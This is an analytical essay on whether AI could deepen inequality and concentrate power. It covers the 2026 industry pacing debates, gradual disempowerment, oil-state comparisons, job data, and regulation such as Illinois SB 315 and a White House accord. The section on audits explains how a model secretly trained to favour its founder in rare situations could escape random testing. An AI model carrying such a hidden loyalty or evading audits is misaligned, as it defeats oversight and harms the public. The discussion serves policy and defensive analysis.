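Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help develop ways to pace AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to coverage collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The letter called for preparing for a possible slowdown and did not commit signers to slowing down immediately.

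The signatories had an advantage that few other workers share. Frontier developers badly need skilled researchers, who can usually find another well-paid job if they annoy their employer. Someone with no savings and a temporary contract takes a much bigger risk by reporting that her team skipped a test. Anthropic's policy includes anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, which should help such a person, but neither replaces her income if she has to leave. Economic insecurity could therefore weaken safety inside a company, although the workers who understand the models best are probably among the most financially secure.

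*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei warned that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers worse. He also thinks that giving up on AI would leave it to authoritarian states, so he wants the United States to slow down while staying ahead.

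President Trump refused to slow the industry, although his administration had halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June. A government may stop one model because of a specific danger and still want the industry as a whole to move as fast as possible.

The companies' positions were not always consistent either. Shortly before the workers' letter, OpenAI, but not Anthropic, had signed a letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft that urged the administration to protect open-source AI. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, so a government would find it hard to control how fast people develop such models.

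Since the election, Amodei has asked for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposals, which would apply to frontier developers but not to smaller companies. Developers would have to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model, submit to outside tests, and give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Regulators could block a model whose abilities had grown faster than its safeguards.

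OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded the same day with their own proposals, for shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. We would expect this from the race model, since a common rule can leave every competitor better off than a race.

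The leading companies may also want rules that keep others from catching up. Expensive audits might do that. Limits on the most capable models would at first help other companies catch up, because they would hold back the leaders while the others approached the same threshold. These limits could then reduce both carelessness and concentration, as long as the regulator applied them to everyone.

In the race model, teams become more careless when they can see each other's capabilities. Evaluators might also avoid this problem, because they could tell rivals whether a company is keeping to the agreed precautions without revealing how good its next model is. Companies might then trust one another's promises more, although they would have to trust the evaluators to keep their secrets.

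### Do insecure people want less caution?

The conditions argument needs evidence that economic insecurity makes people less willing to accept precautions. Climate policy is a natural comparison. A driver who can barely afford petrol may believe that the climate is warming and still oppose a fuel tax. If economic insecurity affects attitudes to AI in the same way, slowing AI down would be harder in a country where many people are insecure.

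But slowing down AI would affect workers and households differently from climate policy. Government action on climate change may put a coal miner out of work, while slowing down AI may let a call-centre worker keep her job. A fuel tax also takes money from drivers every week, whereas most households would not notice any cost from a six-week delay to a new model.

There is little sign that economic worries destroy Americans' support for caution about AI. In the polls described earlier, people cared more about the economy than about AI, yet most still wanted more AI regulation. Voters also rejected data centres, although building them creates jobs.

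National survey results can't show whether job insecurity affects support for slowing AI, because most of that support might come from people with secure jobs. Even if people with insecure jobs were more cautious, their age or occupation might be the reason. A better test would be to tell one randomly chosen group that slowing AI would eliminate local jobs and tell another that it would protect those jobs. The difference between the groups would show how much the fear of losing work affects support for a slowdown.

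Inequality might make most people more cautious. Suppose a country has ten households and a new AI system would raise their total income by 100 this year. Waiting a year would mean losing that gain, but each household thinks the extra safety is worth 5. If the gain is shared equally, each household would lose 10 by waiting, so all ten want to go ahead. If one household gets 82 and the other nine get 2 each, the nine want to wait and only the richest wants to go ahead.

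In the unequal country, voters would choose the delay by nine to one, but the household that stands to gain 82 would have a strong reason to spend money on changing the result. Whether inequality leads to more or less caution therefore depends on whether votes or money decide the matter. A plan to share the profits from AI among all citizens would reduce inequality, but it could also make voters more eager to speed up development, since they would gain more from it.

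The example assumes that all households value safety equally and value an extra unit of income equally. A poor household might need its 2 too badly to want to wait, in which case the pressure would work as the conditions argument predicts. Unequal countries probably contain some people who would wait and others who wouldn't, and nobody has measured which group is larger where AI is concerned.

### How much of the pressure comes from inequality?

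Most of the visible pressure comes from competition. Anthropic gave it as a main reason for dropping its pledge, and OpenAI listed losing ground to competitors among the drawbacks of its September pause. Both want common rules instead of relying on each company to restrain itself.

Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. The company plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for such research. So he wants to wait about four to six times as long when his rivals have to wait too. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Anthropic presents its own waiting period as an experiment and a small first step.

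Changes in inequality can't explain the changes in company behaviour during 2026. Income inequality in the United States was about the same in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge, as in November, when it delayed its next model. The hacks, the growing abilities of the models and the public's dislike of AI are more plausible explanations, though their effects are hard to separate.

Inequality could still affect the overall level of economic pressure, even if it doesn't explain month-to-month changes. It might help explain why the United States had no binding law that would have made Anthropic's pledge safer to keep. The earlier evidence on lobbying and elections suggests this is possible, but it also shows that voters and state governments can defeat the AI industry even in a very unequal country.

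Researchers can't easily test this by comparing countries, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. If an equal, trusting country had its own frontier developer, that company would still face foreign rivals, and the government might be especially reluctant to hold back its only one. A law in that country would also do little to stop a careless developer elsewhere.

The evidence supports only a small part of the claim that inequality lets economic pressure override safety. Economic pressure clearly limits how long companies will wait and what they will promise to do alone. Inequality could directly increase or reduce that pressure by making households less secure, but neither effect has been proven. Its indirect effect through government might be larger, but has not been measured. Anthropic would have had much the same reason to drop its pledge in February 2026 if incomes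 in the United States had been as equal as Denmark's, unless a more equal United States had also passed a law binding Anthropic's rivals.

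## Could AI raise inequality and so weaken the checks on its owners?

Incomes in a fairly equal country might become less equal once AI can do most jobs. Several researchers worry about a feedback loop. Companies would replace workers with AI, which would shift income from those workers to the owners of AI systems, chips and data centres. The government would then collect more of its revenue from the owners and less from everyone else, so it would have less to fear from a strike. The owners would gain more influence over policy, which they could use to keep their taxes low and replace more workers.

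Bell and Korinek think such a loop could speed up after an economic shock, for example if AI displaced many workers at once. A country might then become much more unequal in a lasting way, with ordinary citizens having little political influence. If they are right, the conditions argument and the direct-risk argument describe parts of the same process, because AI would create the inequality that makes concentrated power harder to prevent.

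Only some parts of the loop have evidence behind them.

| Link in the loop | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Companies employ fewer young people in exposed jobs, but AI may not be the main cause |
| Income moves from workers to owners | Conjecture, since no clear shift due to AI is visible yet |
| Governments depend less on citizens | Conjecture for AI, though it has happened in oil states |
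| Citizens lose leverage | Conjecture for AI, and researchers dispute the evidence from oil states |
| Owners gain more say over policy | Owners already spend heavily on politics, with mixed results |

### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how this could happen without a coup or a sudden leap in AI, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They say economies, governments and cultures serve most people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to keep running, so they can't neglect people completely.

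Businesses such as cafés sell to people who can pay because they have jobs. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of the country's income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

AI could replace human workers even if nobody intends it. A company that has people check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. An employer who hires a person has to follow rules on wages and safety and pay social security contributions, but few such rules apply to AI. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers would give employers another reason to use AI.

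Governments would also need fewer educated workers and motivated soldiers, so they would have less reason to build schools or protect political rights. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws that few people understood. Culture could also drift toward ideas that badly harm people. Such ideas tend to die out with their followers, but an idea that spread among AI systems wouldn't need human followers.

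Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on even a well-functioning government to correct the economy's problems would only move the problem. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on the government for that income, but it would no longer depend on them.

People might not notice that they were losing influence, because they could stay as rich as before. Suppose ten households earn equal wages and one of them also owns all the capital. Total income is 1,000, of which 60% is wages, so nine households receive 60 each and the owner receives 460. AI then doubles total income to 2,000 but cuts the share paid in wages to 30%. The nine households still receive 60 each, but the owner's income rises to 1,460, from about 8 times each of theirs to about 24 times. If influence depends on outbidding others, the nine households have lost a lot of it.

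However, gradual disempowerment does not necessarily leave power with a few people. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that AI systems might make so many decisions so quickly that even their owners lose control. Owners can also lose power to other people. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but it lost power to entrepreneurs. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect most people to lose influence, but little reason to expect any particular group to gain it.

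The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. If progress stopped while important work still required people, the people doing that work would keep some of their bargaining power.

### What a general strike would threaten

Suppose that 60 of every 100 units of public revenue come from taxing labour, and that the government can borrow 20 units to get through a general strike. The strike threatens all 60, so the government would have to negotiate. If labour taxes supplied only 15 of every 100 units, the government could borrow enough to cover the loss and wait for the strikers to run out of money.

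The real change could be larger than this. A general strike today also shuts shops and factories, so the government loses sales and company taxes. In a mostly automated economy, the machines would keep working during the strike, and the government would still collect most of the other 85.

But workers' leverage might rise before it fell. If AI did almost all work except maintaining the electricity supply, a strike by a few thousand electricians could threaten nearly all public revenue. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do every task. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore not refute the theory, which makes it hard to test before it is too late to do much about the problem.

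### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

Some governments already depend largely on rents, meaning income from owning something scarce, such as oil, rather than on their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Many of them suffer from a "resource curse", in which natural wealth goes with poverty and bad government.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could do the same to countries that are now rich and democratic. Like Hadshar, they expect governments to invest less in people whose work no longer brings in taxes, and they add that companies would have less reason to offer good pay and benefits. In their example, most parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would have less reason to fund the school.

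*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the share from company taxes in a rich country rose from 11.5% towards these levels, that would be a sign of the curse.

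The comparison has limits, because a government's sources of revenue evidently don't determine how it treats its citizens. Norway and the Congo get a similar share of their revenue from natural resources, yet Norway is one of the richest countries in the world and nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both dictatorships, are a closer comparison. From 1995 to 2014, each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and neither had changed rulers since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers share resource wealth when they fear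 a revolt.

If that is right, a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still look after them. But although Omanis received better hospitals, they didn't gain the right to remove the sultan. Drago and Laine also doubt that fear would restrain a ruler with advanced AI, since surveillance could reveal most plots and armed drones could defeat an uprising.

They expect AI to be worse than oil for two other reasons. Oil runs out, so its producers have some reason to develop the rest of their economies. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials.

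AI also differs from oil in ways that may make it less dangerous. An oil field can produce for decades without being reinvented, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. Oil states can sell to foreigners, but AI companies also need customers at home, and people without incomes buy little. Drago and Laine answer that much of the economy could eventually consist of trade between companies, governments and very rich people. No economy has ever worked like that, so this part of their argument is speculative.

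### Does oil weaken democracy?

The oil comparison is useful only if oil damages democracy. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on fuel exports five years earlier, controlling for factors such as the country's income and previous score.

Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, that amounts to a score about 1.5 points lower.

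Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, so this fits the idea that governments are more accountable when they need people to work. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue from personal and company taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Low taxes may therefore explain part of the link, but something else has to explain most of it. Ross describes his results on causes as suggestive.

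His results also depended on comparing different countries. When he used country fixed effects, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) built *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* around this objection. Countries that rely on oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect their politics, and a weak economy can make a country look dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over much longer periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and in many of their models, resources appeared to help democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found that oil had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights.

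Some oil-producing countries also fit the resource curse poorly. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major producers. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

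Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, offered a way to reconcile the findings. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they agreed that no strong evidence showed a curse before the 1970s. But until then, a few international companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments captured those profits only when they nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference remained after controlling for country fixed effects.

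This evidence makes it fairly likely that oil money has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, but it is much weaker evidence that AI money would bring down democracies. Andersen and Ross think the most credible version of the resource curse is that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic, whereas the worry about AI is largely that existing democracies will decay.

The timing also suggests that it matters who keeps the profits. If AI companies kept nearly all their profits, the government would not gain a large new income, and we could not learn much from the oil studies about what happened next. If the government taxed the companies heavily or took them over, it would look more like a rentier state. That would make the companies less able to buy influence, but it would also make the government less dependent on its citizens.

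### What Norway had before it found oil

Norway is the best-known country to have escaped the resource curse. Its government invests the oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905. When it discovered oil, it already had an efficient civil service with little corruption, a working legal system and a press that scrutinized the government.

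The same essay cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This supports the argument that a windfall's effects depend on the conditions in the society that receives it. A country with strong checks on power might stay democratic through a surge of AI wealth that would destroy democracy in a country with weak ones.

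Ross also noticed that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. His model predicts that a new field producing $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people would lower its democracy score by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000. But the formula produces this difference because the same field is a much larger part of a poor country's economy. The model would predict more harm there even if poor countries managed oil just as well as rich ones.

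Norway's history can't show which condition protected it, because it had good institutions but was also fairly equal, with high trust. The United States is far less equal, and oil didn't obviously harm its politics either, although oil was never as large a part of its economy as of Norway's. If any of these conditions prevented harm, honest and effective institutions seem more likely than equality to have done so.

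Norway also hasn't faced anything close to the full AI problem. About 70% of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the government needs Norwegians to teach, police and defend the country. Strong institutions helped a government that depended on its people use a windfall well, but we don't know if they would be enough without that dependence.

### Is AI replacing workers yet?

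The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over, and compares their trends.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. If employment started at 100 in both groups, it would end at 89 in the first and 110 in the second. The first figure is 19% lower, which is the study's widely reported gap. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

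Companies mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, which can make companies that rely on borrowing hire less. Remote work is another possible cause, because employers may not want to train beginners they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they accounted for either factor, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

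Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for the education levels of different occupations. Graduates may be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The researchers describe their findings as early signs, not proof that AI caused the change.

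SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. This makes the ADP result less likely to be a quirk of one company's clients. But the early date casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since few employers could have changed their hiring because of ChatGPT before the end of that year.

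There is no sign so far of the mass displacement of workers that the loop depends on. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Most of the people whose strikes would hurt a government or a company still have their jobs.

Reduced hiring could still weaken workers in a way that is easy to miss, by making it harder for them to organize. Layoffs anger a group of people who share an employer and may have a union and colleagues willing to support them. Someone who never gets a first job has no employer to strike against and may not know that AI was the reason.

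### Has income moved to owners?

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect a fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century, despite electrification and computers. They wrote in January 2025, so their figure can't reflect any effect AI has had since.

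Even a real effect on young workers would barely change the labour share. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs receive 2% of all pay, and AI has reduced their employment by 19% without changing total income or anyone else's pay. Total pay would fall by about 0.4%, and the labour share would fall from 60% to about 59.8%, a drop that ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide.

Inequality could rise even if the labour share stayed stable. If investors expect AI to replace workers in ten years, they will pay more for shares in AI companies now. Existing shareholders then become richer before any worker has lost a job, and can spend some of that wealth on politics. The AI industry funded the super PACs of 2026 without first replacing most of the workforce. The later steps of the loop may therefore begin before the earlier ones.

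### What could stop the loop?

Falling prices could spread the benefits of AI to people who don't own any of it. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $10 when AI does it. A company that controls the only suitable AI could charge $90 and keep $80 as profit. If several companies competed, the price would fall towards $10, and customers would get nearly all of the $90 saving.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would strengthen this competition. If they stayed only a few months behind the best models, a leading company could charge extra only for what its newest model did better. That would limit the company's profits and its ability to buy influence.

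Competition is better at preventing one AI company from becoming dominant than at keeping workers in a strong position. Neither cheap AI nor open-weight models would restore the wages of the people who used to do the work. A former bookkeeper with no income gains little from cheaper bookkeeping. Profits might also move from AI companies to the owners of chips and the electricity supply. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making basic goods more expensive while digital entertainment became almost free.

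Voting rights may matter more, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. Retired people can't go on strike and pay little tax on wages, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Citizens can evidently keep a lot of influence without paid work, as long as elections are fair and governments obey the results.

The comparison with retired people has limits. They often have savings and homes, and they have working relatives who hope to receive a pension one day. They also live in countries where soldiers, judges and election officials are still human. A population living entirely on government payments would have fewer allies, and AI could make it easier for a ruler to seize power and ignore the voters.

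### How strong would the loop have to be?

A feedback loop can level off. Suppose AI raises the owners' share of national income by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50%. The owners use their new wealth to obtain favourable policies, and each extra point of income gains them a further *r* points. The second increase is 10*r*, the third is 10*r*², and so on. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the total increase is 10 / (1 − *r*).

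| Value of *r* | Total increase in the owners' share | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7 points | 46.7% |
| 0.2 | 12.5 points | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 60% |
| 0.8 | 50 points | 90% |

If *r* were 1 or more, the owners' share would keep rising until something outside the loop stopped it. A negative *r* means voters react to the owners' gains by taking some back, and the same formula applies as long as *r* is above −1.

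Nobody has measured *r* for AI. In the 2026 American elections, the industry spent heavily and lost many of the contests that mattered most to it, which suggests that *r* may be low or even negative when voters are paying attention. It might be higher for tax rules and government contracts that few voters follow.

If the conditions argument is right, *r* is higher in unequal or distrustful countries, so the same advance in AI would shift more income and power to owners there. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can keep *r* low when the new wealth comes from oil.

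The value of *r* would probably also rise as AI took over more work, because owners would have less to fear from strikes.

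## Should inequality and distrust be tackled first, or the concentration of power directly?

If the owners of AI gain influence as it takes over more work, voters may later be unable to win reforms that they could win today. Governments can pass only a limited number of difficult laws in the meantime, so which ones they try first matters.

One approach is to change the economic and political conditions in which AI is introduced. Bell and Korinek recommend stronger unions, tax reforms that stop favouring machines over workers, and antitrust enforcement against companies that capture too much of the gain. They would also limit the political influence of wealth, for example by publicly funding election campaigns and closing the "revolving doors" between government and industry.

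Another approach is to limit power over AI directly. 80,000 Hours lists safeguards such as training AI systems to follow the law, checking them for secret loyalties, protecting whistleblowers and making companies disclose what their systems can do. It also suggests giving several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors, access to the most capable systems when releasing them to everyone would be unsafe. Not everyone who works on the problem supports the whole list, and nobody knows how much of the problem it would solve.

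### How the measures compare

The times in this table are rough guesses, because governments have little or no experience of using these measures on advanced AI.

| Measure | How it works | How long it takes | Who enforces it | Does it work if people distrust the enforcer? | Can wealth undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and transfers | Leave rich people less to spend on politics and make others more secure | A year or two for incomes, decades for wealth | Tax office | Less well, since more people resist paying | Yes, through lobbying and moving assets |
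| Competition law | Blocks mergers or splits up companies | Several years per case | Competition agencies and courts | Mostly, if companies still obey the courts | Yes, through long lawsuits and friendly appointments |
| Collective bargaining over information | Writers, researchers and others license their work to AI companies as a group | Years to organise | The groups themselves, through contracts | Yes, if members trust their own representatives | Partly, since companies can buy from non-members |
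| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outside experts examine models and how developers trained them | A year or two to require, perhaps longer to do well | Auditors and a regulator | Yes, if rival bodies can check the findings | Yes, if companies choose and pay lenient auditors |
| Rules on whom AI obeys | Systems refuse unlawful orders, even from their owners | Months for a company's own rule, years for a law | Developers, buyers and courts | Partly, since the refusal itself needs no public trust | Yes, if an owner can retrain the system |
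| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report wrongdoing without losing their jobs | A year or two | Courts and regulators | No, since employees won't report to someone they distrust | Partly, since companies can pay for silence |

Auditing an AI model for hidden loyalties is difficult. Suppose a founder has secretly trained a model to favour him in one situation out of every million. An auditor who tries 10,000 random situations has about a 1% chance of finding one. Even a million tries would give only a 63% chance, and the auditor would still have to recognise the behaviour as disloyal. Auditors therefore also need to see the training data and the records of who changed the model. 80,000 Hours also recommends better security inside AI companies, to prevent people from inserting hidden loyalties in the first place.

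Rules on whom AI obeys address the separate danger that an army might openly train its systems to be loyal to the head of state instead of the law. A system that followed the law could refuse to fire on a parliament. But someone has to decide what the law is when a president and a court disagree, and a leader who controls the legislature can change the law, as Chávez did with Venezuela's constitution. Such rules would help most against a sudden coup and much less against gradual democratic erosion.

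### Bargaining over what AI learns from

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* suggests that journalists and scientists form groups to negotiate with AI companies over the information they produce. This measure would partly address both inequality and the concentration of power. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Companies that can collect and process huge amounts of it then keep most of the value, while the people who produced it get very little.

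Suppose an AI company would earn $100 million from a model trained on the archives of 1,000 publishers, $99.99 million if one archive were missing, and $40 million without any of them. A publisher negotiating alone can ask for at most $10,000, because that is all the company would lose by refusing. If all 1,000 negotiate alone, they get at most $10 million in total. If they negotiate together, they can threaten to withhold all the archives and ask for up to $60 million.

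A group could also set conditions besides payment, such as licensing its work only if the company reported how it used the model or agreed not to use it for certain purposes. People outside the company would then have some power over it without having to win an election or trust a regulator.

The plan has several obstacles. Competition law may treat joint negotiation as price-fixing, so the paper recommends that competition authorities make clear that it is legal. AI companies have already copied much of what they need, and publishers outside the group can undercut its prices. A rich developer could also pay high fees more easily than a new rival could, though the paper suggests that small developers could build relationships with groups whose information suits their business.

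According to the paper, ordinary regulation would probably not be enough, because AI companies have a lot of political influence and countries find it hard to coordinate their rules. But bargaining groups would need courts to enforce their contracts, and a company strong enough to defeat regulation might also win in court.

### What Illinois requires

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

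From 2028, each of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor to check that it complies with these and related duties. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but may black out trade secrets and other sensitive material. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

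Only the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers would hardly notice it. A bad audit may hurt them more, since customers and investors will be able to read it.

The law does little about hidden loyalties. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also either help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime itself without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A secretly loyal model might qualify if it escaped a customer's control and did enough damage. But if it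 slowly gave its developer's founder influence over a government, there might never be a single incident to report.

Companies also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes, even by their own staff. These protections could stop a rogue engineer from adding a secret loyalty to a model, but probably not the chief executive, who can authorise the change.

The law had strong support from both parties. Legislators filed the bill's first amendment on 11 May 2026 and finished passing the bill on 29 May, with votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. OpenAI's support may mean that the rules are sensible or that they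 place little burden on the company.

Governor JB Pritzker has since created an AI Cabinet to propose further rules through 2027. According to CBS News' *Illinois Governor JB Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*, the cabinet will consider making subsidies or permits for data centres depend on a company's safety standards. That would give the state a much stronger threat than a $1 million fine. But no company has yet been audited under SB 315, so we can't tell how well the law works.

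### What companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports.

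Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would face no fine. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord also leaves open who is qualified to do the audits and what counts as independence. A company could hire an auditor that helped design the controls being audited. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, also notes that the companies did not commit to a common auditor or a single testing method.

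The Accord also protects poorly against hidden loyalties. The companies promised controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A model that the head of a company had made secretly loyal to himself would meet that standard, because it would behave as he intended.

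Trump followed the Accord with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton is considering mandatory incident reporting, so a voluntary agreement could still lead to a binding rule.

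On 3 December, the companies agreed with the task force to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have board committees meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. If they keep these promises, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Voluntary promises can take effect faster partly because nobody has to agree on exact definitions first, but that vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

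### Can inequality fall fast enough?

The main reason to start with direct safeguards is that inequality and distrust may take decades to reduce. Even Mauritius, a great success, needed 22 years to lower its Gini coefficient by 0.13. At the same pace, the United States would need about 20 years to become as equal as Sweden. Trust could take as long to build, because institutions have to behave well for years before people have good reason to rely on them.

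Governments can raise taxes and benefits much faster than this, but they have to overcome opposition from the people who would pay. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million fighting California's proposed billionaire tax, which could cost him $13 billion.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a small group will use AI to take lasting control of a country, which amounts to about 26% over 30 years. Suppose also that either direct safeguards or greater equality would halve the yearly chance once in place. Safeguards that took 2 years to put in place would cut the 30-year chance to about 15%, while greater equality that took 20 years to achieve would cut it only to about 22%.

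But if AI companies got the safeguards repealed after 5 years, the total would be 24%, and greater equality would be the better choice. In this example, the safeguards have to last more than 10 years to do more good than equality. If most of the danger came in the first decade, even short-lived safeguards would be better, because equality would come too late to help.

The choice therefore depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous and how long safeguards last. Forecasts of when AI could replace most workers differ by decades. Some heads of AI companies expect AI that capable within a few years, and if they are right, only direct safeguards could be ready in time. If it takes until the middle of the century, a country has time to reduce inequality and distrust as well.

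### Do safeguards need public support first?

People who would start with social conditions can reply that safeguards don't last unless someone defends them. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the state replaced it less than seven weeks before then. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements the state dropped, including yearly impact assessments and a duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, which gives opponents time to seek similar changes.

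Congress could also restrict state audit rules, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. Pritzker has asked the incoming Democratic Congress to build on state laws instead of replacing them, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*.

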